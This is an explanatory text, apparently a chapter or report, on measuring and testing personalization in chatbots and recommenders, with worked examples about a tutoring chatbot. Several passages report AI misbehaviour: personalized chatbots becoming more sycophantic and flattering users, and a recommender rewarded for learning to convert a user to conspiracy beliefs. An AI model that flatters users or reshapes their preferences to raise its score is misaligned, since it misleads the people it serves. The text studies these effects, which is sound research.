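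An inference from stereotypes can be accurate on average. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about clothing design are women. A system that classifies them all as women is right 80% of the time, but it misclassifies all 200 men. Its inference contains no information about gender beyond the topic. An auditor can detect this by comparing people who share the cue, for instance by checking whether the system distinguishes men from women among those who ask about clothing design.

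The tutoring chatbot's builder can also edit transcripts, as in the earlier check for message length, to test whether the score relies on stereotypes. Changing a student's hobby from chess to football should not change the score.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct the models by steering. Steering towards the user's group worked well, but only when the user had stated that group, so the system already had the right answer. When users had not stated a group, the researchers steered towards "no information", and the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

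### Groups that turned out to be something else

A builder can have an algorithm sort users into groups and then name the groups, instead of starting with a named trait. This is risky because common algorithms such as k-means always return as many groups as the builder requests, even if users vary smoothly.

*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) examined a film recommender that predicts star ratings from a written profile of each user. In the recommender's activations, the profiles formed well-separated groups that looked like types of film fan. The researchers compared these groups with the genre that each of 1,500 users had reviewed most (romance, crime or action). The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.0008. Romance fans made up 46–59% of every group and 53% of all users. The groups reflected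 how the profiles were worded rather than what people watched.

The profiles affected the predicted ratings mostly by raising or lowering them for all films. This shift accounted for 48.5% of the variation in predicted ratings, and only 16.1% depended on the combination of profile and film. Rewriting a romance fan's profile to favour crime raised the predictions by 0.07 stars on average, with no clear difference between genres.

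As the researchers steered the activations from romance towards crime, a probe's estimate of the probability that the user preferred crime films rose from 6% to 100%, while the average predicted rating for those films went from 4.00 to 3.98. Mamie and van den Bergh note that the probe's response was partly guaranteed, because they had built the steering pattern from the same difference between groups that the probe reads. A dashboard connected to this probe would have shown a complete change of taste while the recommendations stayed the same.

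Groups can also be stable and predict something other than what the builder wants. Lyu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery*, grouped about 5,000 people practising for an English test by how they studied, such as watching many videos or often revising their answers. The groups were very stable, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.98 between the original groups and those from repeat analyses on random 80% samples.

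To test what the groups predicted, Lyu and colleagues formed them again from the first half of each person's answers and measured outcomes in the second half. Without this split, the same behaviour could have both placed someone in a group and counted as an outcome. The groups accounted for about 11% of the variation in whether people stayed active and 2% of the variation in whether they finished their sessions. They did not clearly predict how often people answered correctly without help (*p* = 0.09). A small relationship is still possible, but a "revises often" label would be a poor reason to give someone harder questions.

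These groups may not be distinct types. About 65% of the learners fell into one group close to the average, and an algorithm that looks for dense clusters separated by gaps found none. K-means can divide a continuous spread of people at nearly the same places every time, so getting similar groups each time doesn't show that there are gaps between them.

A builder who suspects that a group or score mainly reflects something else, such as age or message length, can include that variable in the analysis and see what remains of the inferred trait. When Kearns analyzed AI models' test scores and added model size as a separate influence on ability, the dominant factor that had seemed to reflect size disappeared.

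### Whether a score means the same in every group

A score can track the right trait within each group and still mean different things in different groups. Measurement invariance requires that people with the same level of the trait get the same score on average, whatever group they belong to. To test it, the one-line model from the start needs an intercept, the expected score of someone whose latent variable is zero:

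observed score = intercept + loading × latent variable + error

The same indicators should reflect the trait in every group, with the same loadings and intercepts. If a loading is smaller in one group, a given difference in the trait between two people in that group produces a smaller difference in their scores. If an intercept is higher, everyone in that group scores too high for their level of the trait.

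Suppose students working in their second language want short explanations as often as other students do, but write shorter messages, so the chatbot scores them eight points higher. Other students average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, so 31% score above the cutoff of 60. Second-language students average 58, and 46% score above it. The score could correlate equally well with the questionnaire in both groups, as happened when models ranked men correctly for agreeableness but scored them too low. Yet many more second-language students would get 80-word explanations they don't want, and they might be the students who most need the longer version.

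The builder can look for such a gap by comparing students from the two groups who choose the short version equally often when the chatbot offers both. With about 100 students in each group, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference. However, it is valid only if the choices mean the same thing in both groups. A second-language student might pick the short version because it is less work to read, even though they would prefer a full explanation in simpler words.

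With several indicators, the builder can run a more formal test by fitting the model to both groups, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ, then forcing the loadings to be equal, and finally the intercepts too. If the model fits clearly worse after one of these steps, that part of the measurement differs between the groups. Equal loadings are enough to compare how strongly the trait relates to other variables in each group, but a common cutoff also requires equal intercepts.

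Comparing languages is harder because the people usually differ as well. In *EviDial*, the procedures separated symptoms more clearly in English, even though they agreed more closely on the same symptom in Chinese. Judgements of the same symptom by different procedures correlated at 0.84 in the Chinese data and 0.55 in the English data, while different symptoms correlated at 0.51 in Chinese and only 0.05 in English. The two datasets also came from different sources, people and questionnaires, so the researchers make no claim about measurement invariance.

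The tutoring chatbot's builder could avoid this difficulty by translating 100 English transcripts into Polish and having the model score both versions. If the Polish versions average eight points higher, the cause must be the language or the translation, because the students and what they wanted haven't changed. Translating the Polish versions back into English and scoring them again would give a rough idea of how much the translation contributed.

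## Inferring preferences from what people choose

Recommender systems and chatbots learn people's preferences mainly from behaviour, such as which links they click, how many stars they give a film and which of two answers they pick. The tutoring chatbot's builder planned to do the same by counting how often students chose the short explanation. Choices are easy to record, but a student's choice can differ from what she says she wants, what she would want if she thought about it, and what would help her.

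### Choice, stated preference, considered preference and need

Suppose the chatbot offers four kinds of help, and a student uses it late at night before a chemistry exam.

| | What the student's answer would be | How the builder could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | She clicks on the bare answer | Record her clicks |
| Stated preference | She has ticked "short explanations" in the settings | Ask her |
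| Considered preference | After trying every format for a week and seeing her marks, she decides on long explanations | Give her time and information, then ask again |
| Need | She would learn most from practice problems | Assign formats at random and test what she learns |

The builder can only approximate her considered preference, because nobody can observe what she would decide with unlimited time and information. Even after careful thought, she can be wrong about what teaches her most, so the last two rows can also differ.

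Students' clicks can predict how many answers without explanations the chatbot will need to give, but they don't show that students would want such answers on reflection.

### What choices leave open

A builder who only wants the preference behind the clicks still has a problem. In a common model of choice, the probability that someone picks an option is proportional to exp(β × utility). Utility is a number for how much the person wants the option, and β describes how closely their choices follow it. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a high β they almost always pick what they want most. With a short and a long explanation, the model becomes:

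P(short) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (utility of short − utility of long)))

Suppose a student picks the short version 73% of the time. Then β times the difference in utility must equal ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Many combinations of β and utility difference give that product.

| β | Utility of short minus utility of long | What the student would be like |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | Barely cares, but chooses carefully |
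| 1 | 1 | Somewhere in between |
| 0.1 | 10 | Badly wants short explanations, but chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −1 | Wants long explanations, and tends to pick what she likes less |

More clicks would make the 73% estimate more precise but wouldn't rule out any row. Offering the same choice twice doesn't help either, because each of the four students would repeat their choice 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

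*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the version of this model that developers commonly use to learn from comparisons between chatbot answers. This version has no β, which is the same as setting β to 1 for everyone. As a result, someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly looks the same as someone who hardly cares.

The last row of the table is an example of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a set of goals and a "planner" that turns goals into actions. They prove that if a set of goals and a planner produce a person's behaviour, the opposite goals with the opposite planner produce the same behaviour. A planner that ignores goals, combined with no goals, also produces it. Their proof assumes that the observer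 already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that when several explanations fit a person's choices equally well, picking the simplest, as scientists often do, does not identify the person's preferences. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, and the explanation that gives the person no goals is among the simplest available. They also argue, less formally, that any explanation people would find reasonable is complicated, because it has to specify where each human bias operates and how strongly. An observer therefore has to add what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake.

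Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. Hardly anyone consistently picks what they like least, so a builder can usually assume that β is positive, which removes the last row. If β is also the same for all of one student's choices, the builder can compare her preferences with one another. A product of 2 in chemistry and 1 in history would mean she cares twice as much about length in chemistry. The builder still couldn't compare her preferences with another student's, because β may differ between them.

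The builder can go further by adding a drawback to one option. Suppose the student picks the short version half the time when it appears after a 20-second delay. She is then indifferent between the two versions, so getting the short one is worth 20 seconds of waiting to her, whatever her β. A second student also picks the short version 73% of the time without a delay, but becomes indifferent only at 60 seconds. Measured in waiting time, the second student's preference is three times as strong, and her choices follow it less closely. This works only if students dislike waiting, which is itself a normative assumption. Comparing the two students also requires that they dislike it equally.

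A builder who only wants to predict the next click under the same conditions needs only the product of β and utility. The builder has to separate the two if the chatbot must weigh one student's wishes against another's, or make choices that serve students better than their own clicks do.

### Users who choose what they do not want

People sometimes choose against their own wishes in predictable ways. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl may make things worse, although the same conclusion would probably be right if the bowl had held salad.

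Their model gives each user of an online platform an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, such as a video, there is a probability *q* that the reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive side may keep the user watching, with probability *p* each time. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". Each item the reflective side wants is worth *v* on average, and every item costs *W*, the value of what the user could be doing instead. On average:

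items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective side also decides whether to visit, and stays away if it expects the net value to be negative. The next table uses *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
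| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would see the same improvement, from five items to nine, in the second and third rows. If it kept making its content more moreish, sessions would lengthen to about 15 items and then drop abruptly to zero. In this example, sessions are longest at the point where the user gains nothing from visiting.

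Inefficient content can also lengthen sessions, even when users aren't acting on impulse. For example, a series of instructional videos may replace one short video that would have been enough. Similarly, a student may spend ten minutes on the tutoring chatbot's explanation because it is absorbing or because it is badly written.

A small survey asking people how long they had wanted to stay could help the platform separate these cases. In the third row, people would say they had wanted five items, though they watched nine. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising this regret, because people who never visit have none, and some moreish content is also more valuable. They suggest using surveys to find where engagement is a good guide to value, and relying on the much more plentiful behavioural data only there.

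The model is theoretical and isn't based on user data. It also handles the identification problem by assuming that the reflective side's wishes are the person's real preferences. Most people would accept that assumption for potato chips, but it is more doubtful for someone who always means to watch documentaries, watches comedies instead, and always enjoys them.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

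*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting engagement, such as whether the user would reply or linger. Participants saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

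Readers liked the algorithm's selection only slightly better overall than the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked its political tweets less than the chronological list's, by 0.18. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological list. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24).

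Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets, ranking them by the participants' answers. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's stated preferences may therefore be a better guide to what they want to read, but not to what is good for public debate.

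There were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had selected half of them, so a real platform ranking by stated preference might give a different result. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A newer study by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests that the kind of engagement matters. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how important 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, were to them. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to express the users' own values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15).

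Likes and reposts correlated fairly well with people's values (0.22 to 0.41). Replies barely correlated with them (0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats), perhaps because people often reply to posts that annoy them. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues think this weighting could explain why the feed departs from users' values, but they have not tested the cause, and their engagement data come from only 149 people. The tutoring chatbot's builder should be equally careful with follow-up questions, which could mean that a student is interested or that the explanation failed.

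### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

If clicks are unreliable, a builder might prefer to ask people directly. But different ways of asking can produce opposite answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

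The two bets are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. They rated their preferences just as strong when their prices contradicted their choices as when the two agreed, so they hadn't been indifferent between the bets.

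Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with 14 students playing for real winnings. They reminded the students of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider before giving final answers. When the students chose the safer bet, they still priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time. The opposite reversal happened only 11% of the time, so carelessness is a poor explanation.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the research that followed. In a Las Vegas casino, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safer bet in a pair put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding by testing 13 possible explanations, including that participants behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. A likely cause is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money. With non-cash prizes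 such as cinema passes or restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than reporting one they already had.

The same thing could happen with chatbot answers. A student might rate a long explanation higher than a short one because it looks thorough, but pick the short one when she has to read one of them. Her ratings and choices would imply opposite preferences, even if she gave the same ratings and made the same choices every time.

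Still, many preferences are stable enough to use. Lichtenstein and Slovic chose bets that were nearly equal in value, where a small shift of attention can change the choice. A student who finds 250 words unbearable will presumably reject them however anyone asks. Reversals also disappeared in two experimental markets where people made repeated decisions, got feedback and lost money by being inconsistent. Everyday choices about software have some of these features, since people use the same tool repeatedly and find out what they dislike. However, the harsh penalties in those markets may have taught people to be consistent instead of revealing preferences they already had.

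A builder can test which preferences are stable by asking about them in two ways. The chatbot could ask students to choose between two lengths one week and rate each length the next, then store a preference only for students whose answers agree. If the two methods often disagree, the builder should rely on the one closest to how the product will be used. If the chatbot has to pick one of two lengths, the builder should use students' choices between them.

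### One model for users who want different things

Companies usually combine comparisons from many people into one model of what users prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's data "hidden context". In their main example, an AI assistant gives advice on applying to American colleges, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A model trained on everyone's comparisons therefore learns to leave the grants out. Most users then have slightly less to read, but low-income users who don't hear about the grants could miss their chance of a degree.

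The comparisons record which answer each person preferred, but not how strong the preference was. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the assistant mentions the grants and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grants produces an average gain of 3.2 units, yet in 80% of the comparisons users prefer the answer that omits them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

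They also prove that the standard method instead ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others. This can have strange results. Suppose the tutoring chatbot tests explanations of 80, 250 and 500 words on 100 students, comparing each pair equally often. Sixty students rank them, from best to worst, 80, 250, 500, and forty rank them 250, 500, 80.

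| Length | Share preferring it to each alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 80 words | 60% over 250 words, 60% over 500 words | 60% |
| 250 words | 40% over 80 words, 100% over 500 words | 70% |
| 500 words | 40% over 80 words, 0% over 250 words | 20% |

The model would learn that 250 words is best, although most students prefer 80. If the builder had never tested the 500-word version, which is nobody's favourite, the model would have learned that 80 words is best. The sixty students who prefer 80 words could also change the result by falsely claiming to prefer 500 words to 250. The average for 250 words would then fall to 40%, and 80 words would win.

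Pooling can be harmless when hidden differences affect every option in the same random way, because the standard method then generally ranks options correctly by average utility. To detect the harmful cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that estimate a range of utilities for each answer. They tested the models on data in which some people had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Without labels showing which question each person had answered, one kind of model attributed 47% of the variation in utility to hidden context, compared with 11% for the helpfulness data alone and 23% for the harmlessness data alone.

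One person's data can also hide the effect of context. A student who always wants short explanations on the bus and long ones at her desk will seem to have no preference if she studies equally in both places. The builder could detect the pattern by recording where or when she makes each choice, or by letting her switch between the two.

### Preferences that the system changes

A system that learns people's preferences can also change them, and their later choices will then seem to confirm its original inference.

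*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why a system might learn to change users' preferences without anyone intending it. In one example, a recommender can show conspiracy theory videos to a man called Bob. He would hate them at first, so the system scores −100 in the first round. But watching turns him into a believer, and the system then scores +100 in each later round. Over five rounds, it gains 300 points by converting him. Rewarding the system for satisfying Bob's preferences at each moment therefore also rewards it for replacing them.

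Sticking to the user's original preferences avoids this incentive but causes a different problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he likes, it will continue to show him conspiracy content and keep him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for systems whose users can change. All eight either permitted influence that users might object to or made the system so cautious that it would often do nothing.

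An earlier, more practical proposal comes from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which suggests predicting how a new recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it. A model learns from past data how preferences respond to what people see. The designer compares the predicted changes with those under a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for how preferences would have changed anyway. In simulations, recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards the same point, and a penalty for departing from the random baseline reduced this. The users were all simulated, so it isn't known how well the method would predict changes in real people.

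The tutoring chatbot's builder could use the same idea by giving a few randomly chosen students a random mix of lengths all term. If the other students' choices move steadily towards what the chatbot has been showing them, and this group's don't, the chatbot is probably causing the change. Its score would then partly measure the effect of its own past decisions.

### Planted preferences and real users

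Studying real preferences is slow, so researchers often test preference inference on simulated users. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, had GPT-4o play users with hidden preferences, such as avoiding spicy food. Another model could ask up to ten questions to learn what it needed for a personalized answer or summary. GPT-4o also judged whether the result fitted every hidden preference. Across these tasks and a guessing game, success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of things to discover.

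This is a fair test of whether a model asks useful questions. When the simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai, GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, first asked about regional dishes and festivals, and didn't get to spicy food until its fifth question. But a prompt gives the simulated user this preference. The simulated user knows it, reports it truthfully and never changes it, so the usual gaps between stated preference, considered preference and need cannot appear.

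Every simulated user in such a test also has a preference, so the success rate doesn't measure how often a model infers one that doesn't exist. Many real users have no such preference, so most of the preferences a model infers among them could be wrong, just as most scowls in the earlier example came from students who weren't angry. Benchmark designers could test for this by including simulated users with no relevant preference, and others who say one thing and choose another.

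Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, compared simulated and real users of their tool, MyScholarQA. The tool reads papers that a researcher has selected, writes a profile of the researcher's interests and uses it to personalize reports on the scientific literature. It did well on a benchmark with simulated researchers and AI judges. For instance, the judges found that 97% of the statements in its profiles were consistent with the papers they cited.

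The team then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each as they used the tool. The scientists were satisfied with 73% of what they judged, and their complaints revealed nine common faults that the benchmark had missed. Some profiles applied something true of one paper to all of the researcher's work. Such a statement can agree with the cited paper and still be wrong about the person. Other faults included suggestions that narrowed a report too much or strayed from the question.

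Balepur and colleagues also tested whether AI judges could catch these faults when told what to look for. Four language models received the same information as the users, a definition of each fault and six examples. They then predicted whether a user had liked an item. There were two liked items for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right 67% of the time, and none of the models did clearly better. Better prompts or specially trained judges might do better. But of 31 papers on personalization from a leading language-technology conference in 2025, only two had run studies with the people who would use the system.

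The interviews are also limited because the participants all worked in one field and judged a single tool during one session. Several expected the tool to save them a lot of time, but Balepur and colleagues note that people find such benefits hard to predict. They recommend longer studies that measure the benefits directly.

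## Testing whether acting on the trait helps the user

Suppose the tutoring chatbot's score for "wants short explanations" has passed every check so far. It gives similar results when measured again, stays stable over a term, and doesn't just measure age or tiredness. Students above the cutoff also choose short explanations more often. The builder still doesn't know whether giving them short explanations helps them learn.

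Even if a trait is real and measured well, knowing it doesn't help a system choose how to treat a user when the same treatment is best for everyone. For example, a doctor who would prescribe the same pill at any temperature doesn't need a thermometer to make that choice.

### Working out what each policy would do

In a hypothetical trial, the chatbot labels 60% of students "short", meaning short explanations. It then ignores the labels and gives each student short or long explanations at random for a term. At the end, all the students take the same test.

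| Label | Share of students | Average score with short explanations | Average score with long explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Short" | 60% | 72 | 75 |
| No label | 40% | 66 | 74 |

From these four averages, the builder can calculate how any policy based on the label would have performed.

| Policy | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Personalize | 0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 74 | 72.8 |
| Reverse the labels | 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 66 | 71.4 |
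| Short for all | 0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 66 | 69.6 |
| Long for all | 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 74 | 74.6 |
| Use another student's label, chosen at random | 0.6 × 69.6 + 0.4 × 74.6 | 71.6 |

The last row is the swapped control. A randomly chosen student has the "short" label 60% of the time, so 60% of students get short explanations regardless of their own label.

The label clearly carries information. Long explanations add 3 points for students with the label and 8 for the others, a 5-point interaction. This interaction is why personalizing beats reversing the labels by 1.4 points and swapping them between students by 1.2. A company could truthfully advertise both results, but giving everyone long explanations beats personalizing by 1.8 points, so acting on the label does harm. Both groups do better with long explanations, so there is no crossover. Learning-styles researchers also failed to find one reliably.

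If *p* is the share of students with the label, the two comparisons that matter are:

gain over swapped labels = *p*(1 − *p*) × interaction = 0.6 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.2

gain over long for all = *p* × (short − long, among students with the label) = 0.6 × (72 − 75) = −1.8

The swapped control mixes the two uniform policies at random, so its average always lies between theirs. A personalized policy that outperforms the better uniform policy must therefore also outperform the swapped control, but a policy can outperform the swapped control and still do worse than the better uniform policy.

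### Four groups in one trial

The calculation leaves out the effect of students believing that the chatbot is adapting to them. False learning-style labels have raised students' scores, so students with this belief may try harder. To separate this effect from the effect of the explanations, the builder needs a sham condition in which students hear that their explanations are personalized but all get explanations of the same length. The next table assumes that this belief adds 2.5 points.

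| Group | Explanations | Students hear that they are personalized | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best uniform policy | Long | No | 74.6 |
| Personalized | Length set by the student's own label | Yes | 75.3 |
| Swapped control | Length set by another student's label | Yes | 74.1 |
| Sham | Long | Yes | 77.1 |

Students in the personalized and sham groups believe the same thing, so the difference between them (−1.8 points) is the effect of tailoring the length. The difference between the sham and the uniform policy (+2.5) is the effect of the belief. A company that compared only its personalized tutor with the old uniform one would see the sum of these effects, a gain of 0.7, and might make the mistake of launching the personalized tutor. The personalized group's lead over the swapped control (+1.2) shows that it matters whose label the chatbot uses.

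Swapping profiles also holds constant the side effects of having any profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses this method to study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily. It tests the same 3,298 items with no user profile, with a matching profile and with a mismatched one. Comparing only the first two conditions would mix the effect of adding any profile with the effect of adding the right one.

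A sham misleads participants, so they should agree beforehand that the researchers may withhold some details, and should learn the truth afterwards. The trial also has to last long enough for the novelty to wear off. If belief still helps after a term, the builder could look for an honest way to get the same effort, such as telling students that long explanations have worked well for others.

The builder should choose the best uniform policy using different students from those in the final comparison. If the trial tested ten lengths and the builder picked the one with the highest average, that average would probably be high partly by luck. The same is true of picking the best of ten cutoffs for the label. One remedy is to make both choices using half of the students and compare the resulting policies on the other half.

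### Outcomes other than satisfaction

Personalization can make people feel better about a product without changing what it does for them. In *Vibe Interventions* (2026), Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues recruited 300 people who wanted to walk more, spend less time on screens or eat more healthily. A language model wrote a small app for each of 240 participants, and for half of them it used a list of the person's interests. The other 60 got a fixed tracker.

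Among people who could not revise their app, those whose app drew on their interests felt more strongly that it was their own. But none of the preregistered outcomes differed clearly between the generated apps and the fixed tracker. With 60 people per group, comparing two groups gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, so the study could easily miss a smaller benefit. Ahmed and colleagues also measured everything at the end of a single session, so the study doesn't show whether anyone walked more.

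For the tutoring chatbot, the main outcome should be a test of new problems that students take without the chatbot, perhaps two weeks after the lesson. The builder should also record how long students spent studying, because a one-point gain may not be worth twice the time. Satisfaction still matters, since students who dislike the chatbot may stop using it. The builder has to name the main outcome in advance because, with ten unrelated outcomes and no real effects, the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time.

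### Why these trials need so many people

Interactions are hard to detect. Suppose a trial has *N* students, half with each label, and gives half of each group short explanations. If test scores have a standard deviation of σ, the overall effect of length is a difference between two averages of *N*/2 students each. The interaction combines four averages of *N*/4 students each:

standard error of the overall effect = σ√(2/*N* + 2/*N*) = 2σ/√*N*

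standard error of the interaction = σ√(4/*N* + 4/*N* + 4/*N* + 4/*N*) = 4σ/√*N*

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall effect, so it takes four times as many students to detect an interaction as an overall effect of the same size. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an overall effect of 5 points takes about 500 students, and detecting an interaction of 5 points takes about 2,000. An interaction of 2.5 points would need about 8,000.

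A small trial that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that personalization doesn't work. With 200 students, the 95% confidence interval would extend 11 points on either side of the estimate.

The builder can test fewer students by randomizing only those whose treatment would change. In the example, students not labelled "short" get long explanations whether the builder personalizes or gives everyone long explanations. Comparing the two policies across all students takes about 3,900 students, because the difference to detect is 1.8 points. Among students labelled "short", the difference to detect is 3 points, so the test takes about 1,400. The builder could find that many by scoring about 2,300.

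Wrong labels also make the crossover harder to detect. Suppose half of all students learn 8 points more from short explanations and the other half learn 8 points more from long ones. If the labels are correct for 75% of each half, a quarter of the students labelled "short" do better with long explanations. The average benefit of short explanations in that group is then only 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 8 = 4 points. The benefit of long explanations in the other group shrinks by the same amount, so the errors halve the crossover, and detecting it takes four times as many students. If the labels were correct 58% of the time, GPT-4o's accuracy on one dimension of learning style, only 16% of the crossover would remain.

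Labelling errors can also remove a crossover completely. If short explanations help half of students by 4 points and hurt the other half by 12, and the labels are 75% accurate, students labelled "short" gain an average of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 12 = 0 points from short explanations. This happens even though the two kinds of student exist and the label is usually right.

A trial that uses the system's own labels already includes this loss, so its result applies directly to the product. If the result is disappointing, the builder can check whether students far from the cutoff, whose labels are more certain, benefited more. If they did, a more accurate measure of the trait might help.

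### Trials with chatbot users

In their five-day trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues compared the persona and memory versions of the chatbot with one that had no personal information. Participants rated both personalized versions as clearly more personalized. They also felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and useful, but these increases were about the same in all three groups. Without the unpersonalized group, the researchers might have mistaken an effect of repeated use for an effect of personalization.

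After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so it differed from the control only in its instructions on how to personalize. Those instructions may therefore explain the gap. A swapped control would have separated the effect of the instructions from the effect of the personal information throughout the trial.

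Some other outcomes did depend on the version. People in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while those in the persona group did not. The trial was large enough to detect moderate effects but could have missed small ones. The chatbots had instructions to use what people had told them without speculating further, so the results apply to stated information, not inferred traits.

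Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *PRISM-X*, which included a strong uniform policy. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked with four chatbots without knowing which was which.

| Chatbot | How often people preferred its first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model (100-point scale) |
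|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a learned profile of this person | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a written description of this person | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Training on everyone's ratings, without personalization, produced three-quarters of the gain. The individual profile added 1.46 points, a small but statistically significant improvement. Comparing the personalized model only with the generic one would have made the benefit of personalization look four times as large. The trial had no swapped control, so another person's profile might have produced some of the 1.46 points too.

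The chatbots given written descriptions seem to have done badly mostly because they gave shorter answers, so the result doesn't show that describing a user to a model is generally harmful. The two trained models also became more sycophantic, and people rated more sycophantic conversations higher, so higher ratings may overstate how much the training helped users.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When it ranked the real conversations, it picked the person's favourite chatbot 40% of the time, versus 25% by chance. It also ranked the pooled model slightly above the personalized one, the reverse of the human result. Simulated users may be good enough to identify a poor chatbot, but they are a risky substitute for people when the difference between chatbots is this small.

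Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, predict a larger benefit. They estimated people's tastes from about 115,000 votes between pairs of chatbot answers, then calculated how often people would prefer an answer selected from ten models to the single best model's answer. People would prefer the selected answer 54% of the time if it were chosen by prompt alone, 55% if each user were given one favourite model, and 65% if it were chosen by both prompt and user. Much of the value apparently comes from knowing what a particular user wants for a particular task, which a fixed label such as "short" can't provide.

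These figures come from a simulation, and the 65% assumes that the system knows the user's tastes and can choose from all ten answers. A system that learned tastes from 40 choices and had to pick one model in advance would win only 53% of the time. A win is also a predicted preference, so it doesn't show that the user got better help. The personalized selections came from models with lower average benchmark scores than the best single model (63 versus 70).

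### Personalized persuasion

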